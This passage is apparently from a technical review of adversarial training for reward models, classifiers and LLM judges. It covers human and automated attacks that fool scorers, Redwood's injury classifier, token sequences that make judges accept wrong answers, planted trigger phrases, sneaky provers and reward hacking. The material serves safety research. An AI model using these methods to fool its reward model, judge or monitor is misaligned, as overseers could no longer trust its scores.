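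Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial questions about the same passages. The table shows how often a RoBERTa model gave exactly the right answer after training on 11,330 questions. The adversarial questions come from the group that tried to fool BERT.

| Test | Ordinary questions | Adversarial, chosen at random | Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT |
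|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial test built against RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| SQuAD | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| NewsQA | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests but usually hurt on the 12 outside datasets, which include the last four in the table. DROP is an exception, but its creators had also asked workers to fool a model. When the team trained BERT instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of the 12. Adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones reduced the harm, though ordinary questions still gave better results on many datasets.

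The questions that fooled BERT usually made worse training data than a random sample of everything the same group had written. The bonus probably explains part of this. If a question about a date fools the model 5% of the time and one that needs arithmetic fools it 40% of the time, the expected bonus is less than one cent for the date question and six cents for the arithmetic question. Writers who notice this will stop asking about dates. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. Keeping only the questions that fool the target model skews the data further towards its weaknesses, so a model trained on them gets too few examples of everything else.

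*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens over many rounds. The team used natural language inference with only two labels and ten passages, so that models could improve quickly. Three groups wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds. One group saw no model, another faced a model that never changed, and the third faced a model retrained after every round. The team kept a statement only if three checkers agreed on its label or, when they disagreed, if four out of five did.

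For the test, researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten passages without using a model, and the team discarded 21 after checking the labels. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but after that, more of it helped little. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the dynamic adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the other model. People scored 93.2%.

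The dynamic data was also more varied. Its statements were longer, averaging 12.1 words against 10.1, and contained fewer clues to the label. A classifier given only the statement, and not the passage, predicted the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary data. Each dynamic example cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues still considered it better value because a small number of them helped more than many ordinary ones.

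### What explains the difference

Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies tested their models. Wallace and colleagues used new statements about the passages their models had trained on, while Kaushik and colleagues also used datasets with different kinds of passages and questions. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, the advantage disappeared, and models trained on all three kinds of data were about as accurate as the model they had started from. So neither study found that adversarial data generally helps with unfamiliar text that nobody wrote to fool a model.

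The number of rounds matters too. Kaushik and colleagues ran one round, and ordinary data was also ahead after the first round of the longer study. But more rounds mean more data. By the end, even the group whose model was never retrained had produced data that gave significantly better results than ordinary data. Some of the late advantage must therefore come from having many adversarial examples, about 700 per passage. The questions written against BERT covered 3,412 training passages, with about three questions each. Collecting 700 for each passage would take 2.4 million questions, which would cost $2.4 million at a dollar each.

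These differences do not explain why adversarial data hurt performance on outside datasets in one study and made no difference in the other. The starting models may explain it. Wallace and colleagues began with a model already trained for the task on three large datasets, which may have protected it, just as mixing in existing questions reduced the harm for Kaushik and colleagues. However, the tasks also differed, and neither study ran many rounds on a broad set of passages.

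Some of the benefit also depends on which model the workers attacked. Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the data collected against RoBERTa. It reached 85.8% accuracy with dynamic adversarial data and 83.1% with ordinary data, a reduction in errors of only 16%. A developer who replaces the underlying model between generations of a reward model could therefore lose some of the benefit of the adversarial data.

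### Hardening a classifier for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to eliminate rare failures. A language model added one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to block any sentence that introduced an injury, including illness or death. They chose this task because people without special training could recognise failures. Contractors saw the classifier's live score and could submit an example they considered injurious once it scored below 5%.

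The classifier initially trained on 166,210 labelled examples. The team then replaced some of these with adversarial ones, keeping the total the same. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand and another 4,904 with a rewriting tool, and the language model GPT-3 generated 12,514 paraphrases of handwritten attacks. Labellers found an injury in 46% of the handwritten examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the examples written with the tool, so many of the attacks failed the label check.

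The tool highlighted the words that affected the score most. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements from another language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. In one published session, the attacker started with a sentence about searching over a hundred bodies, which the classifier scored at 67%. After 23 minutes of replacing words and editing by hand, the attacker had lowered the score to 0.2%.

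Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44 (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). With the tool, it rose from 13 minutes to 26. At 26 minutes each, finding 1,000 failures would take more than 430 hours.

Adversarial training did not measurably improve the classifier on ordinary stories. In a random sample with 2,447 injuries, the classifier missed two before the training and two afterwards. These misses are too few to rule out a real change in either direction. The classifier missed so few even before the training because Ziegler and colleagues set a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences.

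Contractors mostly found examples that described injuries indirectly. In one, a woman has just slit someone's throat with difficulty, and the added sentence has her explain that another character made it look easy the day before, so the reader has to infer an earlier killing. A researcher using the same tool found a much more blatant failure after about an hour. The added sentence began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with a rambling list about camouflaged ships and espionage. The classifier let it through even after adversarial training.

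In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) blamed the instructions, which told contractors to get the lowest possible score while keeping the sentence injurious. Contractors therefore wrote borderline cases. Consistent with this, labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial test examples but only 0.4% of ordinary ones. A search for errors in a reward model could just as easily produce mostly the contested pairs described earlier. One way to avoid this would be to pay more when checkers find the overrated response much worse than the other, rather than paying the same for every success.

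The same post gives two reasons to doubt that the longer search times reflect general robustness. Many contractors reused simple tricks, and the team retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. So the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of these attacks without getting better at recognising injuries. dmz recommends collecting small batches and retraining after each one, so that contractors soon stop earning money from old tricks.

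A stronger model would not necessarily solve the problem. A commenter on the post found that GPT-3 missed a similar, obvious death in a text when it answered directly but recognised it when it reasoned step by step. Nate Thomas, one of the researchers, replied that the example was tailored to a different classifier, and that the relevant test is how easily someone can find a model's failures by attacking that model.

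### Human adversaries for critics and judges

OpenAI has paid contractors to fool a model that does work similar to a judge's. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers written by a model. They were supposed to check that a critic, a language model that writes critiques of answers, missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the critic and for the researchers. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered answers. OpenAI used these ratings to train a reward model, which it used to train the critic, and it gave the contractors an updated critic twice during the collection.

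Having contractors insert the bugs themselves makes the labels more reliable, because they know where each bug is and can tell whether a critique has found it, even if the bug would be hard to spot. This works less well for faults that nobody can insert cleanly, such as poor judgement in a counselling reply.

People have often had a smaller role in more recent work on reward models. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, used people only to check finished attacks. Human attackers still take part in contests. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) drew on solutions from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle in which entrants tried to manipulate LLM judges. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have paid workers to attack a reward model or judge over several rounds, or compared paid attackers with an automated search on the same budget.

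Automated search is probably better than people at finding strange strings that affect a scorer for no sensible reason. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched for short token sequences that make a judge accept a wrong answer. Its sets of sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations, compared with 54–72% for a curated list of ten. People would struggle to guess such sequences and have no reason to try most of them.

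People have a clearer advantage when an error depends on meaning. About 58% of the *Adversarial NLI* examples that an expert analysed required outside knowledge or additional facts, such as knowing that Rwanda has no coast. The contractors' indirect descriptions of injuries also required inference. Because a person supplies the label, the method can also expose an error that every available reward model shares, which a search for disagreement between models would miss.

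Ziegler and colleagues tried to replace their contractors with a language model. They rewarded it for writing text that two classifiers scored very differently, much as Adv-RM later did with two reward models. Often the text was harmless and one classifier had wrongly flagged it, and the model kept writing similar examples. Ziegler and colleagues argued that an adversary can't be relied on to know better than the best classifier, because if it did, its knowledge could be used to build a better classifier. That argument is weaker when the more knowledgeable model is too slow or expensive to score every response in training, since a developer can still use it on a few thousand attacks.

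## Retraining on the collected cases and testing the result

A developer with a set of labelled hard cases has to decide how to train on them. The developer can train the reward model on every pair collected so far or only on the latest ones, and can start from scratch or continue from the previous version. The developer can also keep using earlier reward models alongside the new one. Policy training can restart from the original starting point or continue from where the last round ended.

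### Four rounds in a simulation

Wolf and colleagues compared most of these options using a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Each round had six steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model marks one response in each pair as preferred.
3. The researchers pool the new pairs with earlier ones, or set some or all of the earlier ones aside.
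4. They train a new reward model on these pairs, always starting from the same base model.
5. They use this reward model alone or combine it with those from earlier rounds.
6. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it for 6,000 steps.

In this loop, the policy itself does the searching, so there is no separate adversary. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every setting.

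| Choice | Option | Result by round four |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All pairs so far | Best, especially at a KL divergence of 50 to 200 |
| | Equal sample from each round, total held constant | Slightly better than the latest pairs alone |
| | Latest pairs only | Much better than a single round |
| Reward model | Latest only | As good as the combinations at 70 million parameters |
| | Average or lowest score of all rounds' models | Close to pooled data at 160 million parameters |
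| | One model with averaged weights | About the same as the latest only |
| Policy start | Original policy | Most reliable |
| | Part of the way from the last start to the last result | Improves each round, but the worst runs don't recover |
| | Last trained policy | Average gold score never above zero in rounds three and four |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Fourth-round policies that had restarted from the original policy still had positive gold scores at that divergence, however the researchers had combined the data.

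Pooling probably worked best because it gave the reward model more data. By the fourth round the pooled set held 4,000 pairs and the other two held 1,000 each. The equal sample also contained pairs from every round, but it barely beat the latest pairs alone, so keeping old examples seems to matter less than having many examples. Fresh examples clearly helped too, because a reward model trained on the fourth round's 1,000 pairs did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number of pairs from the original policy. Wolf and colleagues didn't try collecting all 4,000 labels in the first round, so it's unclear how much of the pooled result depends on using several rounds.

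Restarting the policy wastes the computation from earlier rounds, but continuing is risky. Long training makes a policy's responses more and more alike, and a better reward model can only reinforce good responses that the policy still produces. The compromise in the table averages network weights:

new start = (1 − η) × last start + η × last result

With η at 1, the policy continues from the last round, while smaller values undo part of that round. This option improved steadily and benefited from the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that with more rounds it could catch up with restarting.

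Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores remained after four rounds under every setting. Theory also gives a reason not to expect the loop to settle. Earlier work proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the next round's data. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

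These models are tiny by current standards, so the details may not carry over. The first-round reward models were trained on only 1,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The first-round collapse may therefore be worse than a real developer would see, which would make the later rounds look more effective. The gold model also labels consistently, unlike human annotators, who often contradict each other.

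### Weekly rounds with crowdworkers

Anthropic was already running such rounds with people in 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of training examples in that range. So they trained the best policy they could and asked crowdworkers to compare its responses. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process.

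*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that rounds usually take place about once a week. It says Meta's Llama 2 project worked the same way and kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in its training data throughout. Updating reward models this way has since become normal, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely do only one pass.

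Bai and colleagues pooled their data and restarted their policies, the two choices that later did best in the simulation. They also worried that training would narrow the range of responses and so make the new comparisons less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

They then ran a comparison missing from the simulation, in which the amount of data was held equal. One policy was trained with a reward model built from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. The other policy's reward model used the same number of comparisons, split evenly between early models, best-of-n selection and the policies from the loop. Both policies had 52 billion parameters and the same training settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one trained with the mixed data. Fresh responses therefore helped more than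 additional responses from early models, although some of the benefit may have come from the best-of-n third of the data.

The new comparisons were also harder. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the early models, 70% from best-of-n selection and 67% from the loop. A developer who tests each round's reward model only on that round's data could see accuracy fall while the reward model improves.

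The same project shows how collecting only bad examples can go wrong. In conversations meant to provoke harmful replies, crowdworkers continued with the more harmful of two responses. The data therefore taught the reward model what to avoid but contained few examples of a skilled reply to a harmful request. At one stage, many policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling any user who sounded displeased to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead. An adversarial search has a similar weakness if it adds many terrible responses but nothing that helps the reward model rank good ones.

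### Continuing with the same reward model

Neither of these studies tested whether to restart the reward model's training or continue it. Pathmanathan and Huang did continue training, but only on the new pairs, and accuracy ended close to guessing. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide larger and more recent evidence in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained policies and reward models with about 9 billion parameters and simulated human choices with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

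The baseline collected every choice from the original policy before training anything. A second method trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch after every 25,600 choices, using all the data collected so far. A third adjusted both models slightly after every 64 choices, without restarting. Both alternatives did much better than the baseline. The best results came from a version of the third method that requested a choice between the two responses, out of sixteen, on which the predictions of an ensemble of small output networks varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the result the baseline reached with 200,000.

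When Asghari and colleagues first tried continuous updating, the policy's win rate eventually collapsed. They could delay this with a lower learning rate or go back to an earlier version of the policy, but both options reduced performance. They show that adding a small constant to the policy's training signal prevents the collapse, but they don't explain why. For each pair, the signal for a response is the predicted chance that people prefer it, minus 50%. If one response has a 70% chance of being preferred, it gets +0.20 and the other gets −0.20. Adding a constant of, say, 0.01 makes these +0.21 and −0.19, so training encourages responses slightly more than it discourages them.

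Asghari and colleagues kept training the same policy throughout, the approach that worked worst for Wolf and colleagues. The difference is most likely due to timing. Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps against a fixed reward model, long enough to ruin the policy, whereas Asghari and colleagues' reward model received new labels on the policy's current responses almost immediately. Their reward models were also more than fifty times larger than Wolf and colleagues'. However, few developers can get human labels that quickly, and Asghari and colleagues measured only how much the policies improved. They didn't attack the reward models or test how much more optimisation those models could withstand.

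### Adding data without an adversary

Developers can also create new training pairs from the data they already have. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do this because some features of a response, such as length or bold type, can predict the label regardless of the prompt. If 80% of preferred responses are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always scoring the longer response higher.

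One remedy is to shuffle responses between prompts. Suppose the prompt asks how to boil an egg, and the dataset also contains answers about tax returns and train tickets. Either of the original egg answers beats an answer about tax, and an answer about tax ties with one about trains. A well-formatted but off-topic answer loses to an on-topic one, so formatting alone no longer predicts the label. Borrowing the responses from two other prompts gives 14 new pairs for every original one, eight with a winner and six ties.

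Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. To find the ones that exposed errors, Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 20 percentage points. This increased the dataset from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so the model was wrong by that much on roughly a third of the pairs it scored.

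Retraining raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The effect on policies looks larger. With DPO, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5% on a benchmark that corrects for length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without the correction. An older method that removes only the effect of length reached a corrected win rate of 48.3%, so most of the corrected gain could come from fixing that one well-known flaw.

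Liu, Xiong and colleagues also planted a flaw in the training data. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the preferred responses before training, then added it to some of the candidates in best-of-n sampling. The ordinary reward model picked responses with the phrase more often than the robust one did. This test is useful because the researchers know exactly which flaw to look for. However, shuffling can't help with errors that depend on the prompt, such as a wrong date in an otherwise good answer.

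*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs of that second kind. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then rewrite an answer to make one of them better or worse. The label depends on whether the rewrite improved or worsened the answer. Crome also uses pairs of off-topic answers labeled as ties, and it keeps only the pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. It doesn't need a list of the features that the reward model might wrongly reward.

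The table shows results for 9-billion-parameter reward models. The open model Gemma 3 27B wrote the new answers. The last column is the average on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways that shouldn't change which response is better, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Safety part | Reasoning part | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
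| Ordinary | 80.6% | 76.1% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 73.8% | 87.4% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 83.5% | 91.1% | 67.9% |

RRM improved reasoning here but made safety worse, while Liu, Xiong and colleagues found the reverse with a different training set. Adding data that doesn't target a particular flaw can shift errors from one category to another, and a developer can't predict which category will get worse.

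Crome also chose better responses than RRM in best-of-n sampling, as judged by GPT-4. It won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at n = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at n = 32. The gap widened because there were fewer ties, while the ratio of wins to losses stayed at about two to one. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless take the wider gap as a sign of robustness to rare flaws. Choosing the best of 32 also applies only 2.5 nats of optimisation, far less than reinforcement learning usually does.

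Neither method needs an adversary, so both need much less compute than Adv-RM. But they only produce ordinary answers, answers to other prompts, and rewrites, so their data is unlikely to include the strange text that an adversary or an over-optimised policy writes. That may be why Bukharin and colleagues found that policies trained on RRM were much less stable than those trained on Adv-RM's reward models.

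### Editing the reward model directly

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, argue that collecting data and retraining for every newly discovered exploit is too expensive. They change the reward model's last layer instead. This layer computes the score as w · h, where h is a list of numbers that the network produces for the response and w is a fixed list of weights. To find the direction that an exploit takes, they collect pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed response to a good one, and average the differences between the two responses' h. Then they subtract the part of w that points in this direction:

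new w = w − αPw

Here P projects onto the directions of all the exploits they want to remove, and α sets the strength of the edit.

For example, suppose w is (2, 1), the good response has h = (1, 3), and the flawed one has h = (3, 1). Their scores are 5 and 7, so the reward model wrongly prefers the flawed response. The difference between the responses is (2, −2), and the part of w in that direction is (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting α times that part with α = 1 gives new weights of (1.5, 1.5), and both responses score 6. With α = 1.25, the weights are (1.375, 1.625), and the good response scores 6.25 while the flawed one scores 5.75.

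The best values of α for the eight reward models in the study ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. When α is above 1, the edit penalises a feature rather than just removing its effect on the score. The directions also overlapped with a general direction for polished, elaborate writing, so a strong edit could lower the scores of good answers that are well written.

To test the method, Liu, Bo and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in 13 categories. For 784 of them, two lawyers prepared questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then added one flaw to each answer, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other pairs come from an existing benchmark. Eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs on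 average, but accuracy was much lower in some categories. One 3-billion-parameter model was right on every pair in a category of broken reasoning but on only 21% of pairs in which the flaw was missing caveats.

HARVE edited each model using its three or four weakest professional categories. Liu, Bo and colleagues report that accuracy on these categories rose by an average of 21.1 points, which was 13.7 points more than with the better of two fine-tuned versions. A simple average of the results they list gives about 24 and 17 points instead. On the remaining categories, five models improved and three got slightly worse.

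This is weak evidence against collecting data. About 157 professional pairs, a fifth of the total, were available for training, and they were mixed with three to five times as many general pairs for fine-tuning. Adv-RM used about 1,000 attack pairs and retrained from scratch. HARVE needs less retraining and fewer examples, but it still depends on the search to supply labelled examples of each exploit. It can only reweight what the network already computes. If h is the same for a sound legal argument and a subtly wrong one, no choice of w will separate them. Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't train a policy on the edited models, so it's unknown how quickly a policy would learn to exploit another direction.

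### What benchmark accuracy misses

Most of these studies judge a reward model mainly by its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, which is easy to measure. High accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of robustness. *reWordBench* (2025) found that all the top models on RewardBench were brittle under small changes that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking. Training reward models to be more consistent under such changes also led to better policy outputs, as rated by LLM judges. A few of the altered pairs may be mislabeled, since language models wrote some of the paraphrases with only small-scale manual checks.

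A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in best-of-n sampling better than its performance in reinforcement learning. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its test picked better solutions in mathematics and programming. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, could do well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lag behind in reinforcement learning. Even among well-matched reward models, benchmark scores did little to predict training results. One model scored 68.7 and another 60.0, yet the policies trained with them averaged 59.8 and 60.1 on later tests.

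*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) presents a benchmark designed to predict the result of training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with that result, which would explain about 59% of the variation between reward models. The paper also suggests that a reward model's worst results may predict training better than its average. This would make sense, because a policy can concentrate on whichever weakness yields the most reward.

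Adversarial hardening can improve a reward model without much change in its score on such tests. Adv-RM kept policies from deteriorating for much longer, but it barely changed the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench.

### Replaying old attacks and making new ones

A developer could keep the attacks that fooled the old reward model and check whether they fool the new one. This shows whether retraining fixed the known cases, but it exaggerates the overall improvement. Suppose two reward models each misjudge 10% of pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test of only the pairs the first model gets wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%, even though the two are equally accurate overall.

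A reward model retrained with only a new random seed could appear more robust to the collected attacks. In Adv-RM's gold-reward experiment, the second reward model differed from the target only in the order of its training data. It would have passed a replay of the successful attacks even though it was not trained on any hard cases. A fair comparison needs a control reward model that is retrained on the original data alone and tested on the same attacks.

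In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this bias with 18 language models. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the test examples that the classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples. On one natural language inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

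The harder tests ranked the models unreliably. The order depended on which model had filtered the examples, and that model almost always fell, often by several places. When scores lie within a few points of each other, a handful of examples can also change the order. Stronger filters left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the rankings depended increasingly on contested labels. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in tests written by people to fool a model, but had only a few such datasets. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the attacked model to measure how hard a test is.

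Testing the new reward model with a newly trained adversary avoids the bias, provided the adversary gets the same budget as the first one. Bukharin and colleagues did this after each round of Adv-RM, and the attack stopped working after two rounds. But an adversary trained with the same method will search for the same kind of flaw, and Tamber and colleagues found that hardening against some kinds of edit gave little protection against another. A convincing test therefore needs at least one kind of attack that the developers didn't use in training.

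### Training a policy on the new reward model

Training a fresh policy is the most direct test, because it applies the optimization pressure that the reward model has to withstand. Developers continue training past the point where they would normally stop and track quality with an independent measure. They can then compare reward models by how much quality rises and how long it takes to fall. In Adv-RM's gold-reward experiment, hardening mainly affected the decline.

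Comparing two policies by training steps can mislead if one changes more slowly, because its gold score would decline later even if its reward model were no more accurate. Wolf and colleagues avoid this by comparing gold scores at the same KL divergence.

Outside a simulation, there is no gold model to supply the independent measure. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained policies on the first reward model and scored them with the second. The two scores agreed early on, but then the second fell increasingly below the first. The gap was smaller for larger reward models. This check is easy enough to repeat every round, but both halves come from the same crowdworkers, so it can't detect mistakes that the two reward models share.

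For a stricter test, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training. The policies from the loop improved significantly, but the crowdworkers' ratings didn't match the improvement the reward models had predicted.

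## Training a detector or judge against an adversary that keeps adapting

In the loops described so far, an adversary attacks a fixed scorer, and the developers retrain the scorer once they have a batch of hard cases. The adversary and scorer can instead train in alternation, with turns as short as a few updates. The scorer, or a separate detector, trains on the adversary's latest outputs, and the adversary then trains against the updated version. New tricks then enter the training data soon after they appear. But each side keeps changing what the other has to learn, so training can cycle without progress or collapse. Every turn also needs correct labels for text that the adversary has optimised to look better than it is.

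### Provers and verifiers

Grade-school mathematics avoids the labelling problem because every question has a known answer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used such questions for an early version of this game at OpenAI. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scores them. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

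In each round, the verifier first trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions using the Bradley–Terry loss. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the new verifier. Both models restart from their original weights every round, so only the verifier's training data change.

The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score exceeds the average for the same problem and role. When a solution scores 0.8 above the average, the sneaky prover earns +0.8 if the solution is wrong and −0.8 if it is correct. Any solution below the average earns −1. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving a solution its full score if its correctness fitted the role and a fixed penalty if it didn't. With that rule, later verifiers weren't consistently harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles,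 so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training separate sneaky provers with three different reward rules. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks for several more rounds. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover of equal ability can predict its mistakes, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

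They also ran a version without roles, which is close to ordinary RLHF. They trained the prover only to raise the verifier's score, stopped when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and added solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data. Over-optimisation generally took longer to begin in later rounds, although one size of verifier got somewhat worse along the way. So with reliable labels, the loop can work even if the policy is the only adversary.

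People would have trouble supplying those labels. The sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound apart from one subtle flaw, such as translating words into the wrong equation. In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may have been flawed, contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately over the rounds. In a field without an answer key, the labels could therefore become less accurate as the adversary improves.

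The game also made the helpful prover less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, at about 60% compared with 80%. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss by splitting the prover into a solver, which is trained for correct answers, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solutions in a form the verifier can check. With much smaller models, the translator's solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's and 22.3% for the paper's version of the original game. A sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but two rounds are too few to show whether that would continue.

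### Checking the steps of a solution

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which appeared earlier as an example of labelling without people, switches between the two players much faster. A generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution, trying to make it wrong in a way the reward model accepts. Both are 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and each trains for five updates while the other stays fixed. They receive these payoffs:

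| Rewritten step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

An obvious error is safer for the generator than a correct step, because it earns 0 instead of −1. The algorithm that assigns the true labels therefore requires the rewritten step to be between half and twice as long as the original, differ in no more than 35% of the text, and have a similar meaning. The algorithm also treats algebraically equivalent rewrites as correct, which reduces the risk of mislabelling valid steps, but it could still label a true statement about something else as wrong.

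The generator's errors became harder to spot during training. In one problem, a die is rolled twice and the numbers on its faces change after the first roll. At training step 500, the generator miscounted the odd faces. At step 3,000, it correctly calculated a 2/6 chance of success after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then averaged the two to get 1/4. Weighting them by the probabilities of an odd and an even first roll, 1/3 and 2/3, would have given the correct answer of 2/9.

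The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model when the finished reward model guided larger models through problems step by step. However, the individual results, for four models on five tests, average only about 2.3 points. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but fell slightly on MATH500, the test most like the training data. So training against an adversary seems to have helped most on unfamiliar problems.

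In reinforcement learning, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the reward model's scores reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% with the earlier process reward model and 80.0% with a reward based only on the final answer. A policy can therefore learn from the scores, but these results don't measure how much longer it could train before exploiting them.

These gains depend on keeping the game stable. Both players get a bonus for varied output, and the optimiser uses each player's previous gradient as well as its current one to dampen cycles. With both removed, the method did worse than the earlier reward model on all three benchmarks used for this comparison. Training against an adversary can therefore produce a worse reward model than training on a fixed dataset.

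The finished model still missed some kinds of error. It accepted a proof that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where its conditions might not hold. The paper suggests that the generator rarely produced errors of this kind. That would also explain why a larger generator improved results more than a larger reward model did.

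### The Hacker and the Auditor

Most preference data have no answer key. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead use a guess based on the reward model's internal activations. They leave the reward model unchanged and train two other models. The Hacker is a language model that searches for responses with undeservedly high rewards. The Auditor is a small network that estimates the probability that a response deserved its reward.

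The Auditor's input is the 4,096 activations that the reward model's last layer turns into a score. Very different responses can get the same reward, but the Auditor can distinguish them if their activations differ.

For its examples of honest responses, the Auditor uses preferred responses from the original dataset that also pass a check specific to the task. The examples of exploitation have to come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. Beigi and colleagues select the suspicious ones by comparing each with the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt:

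C = cosine of the angle between (h_Hacker − h_rejected) and (h_preferred − h_rejected)

G = max(0, (r_Hacker − r_preferred) / |r_preferred − r_rejected|)

S = (1 − C) × G

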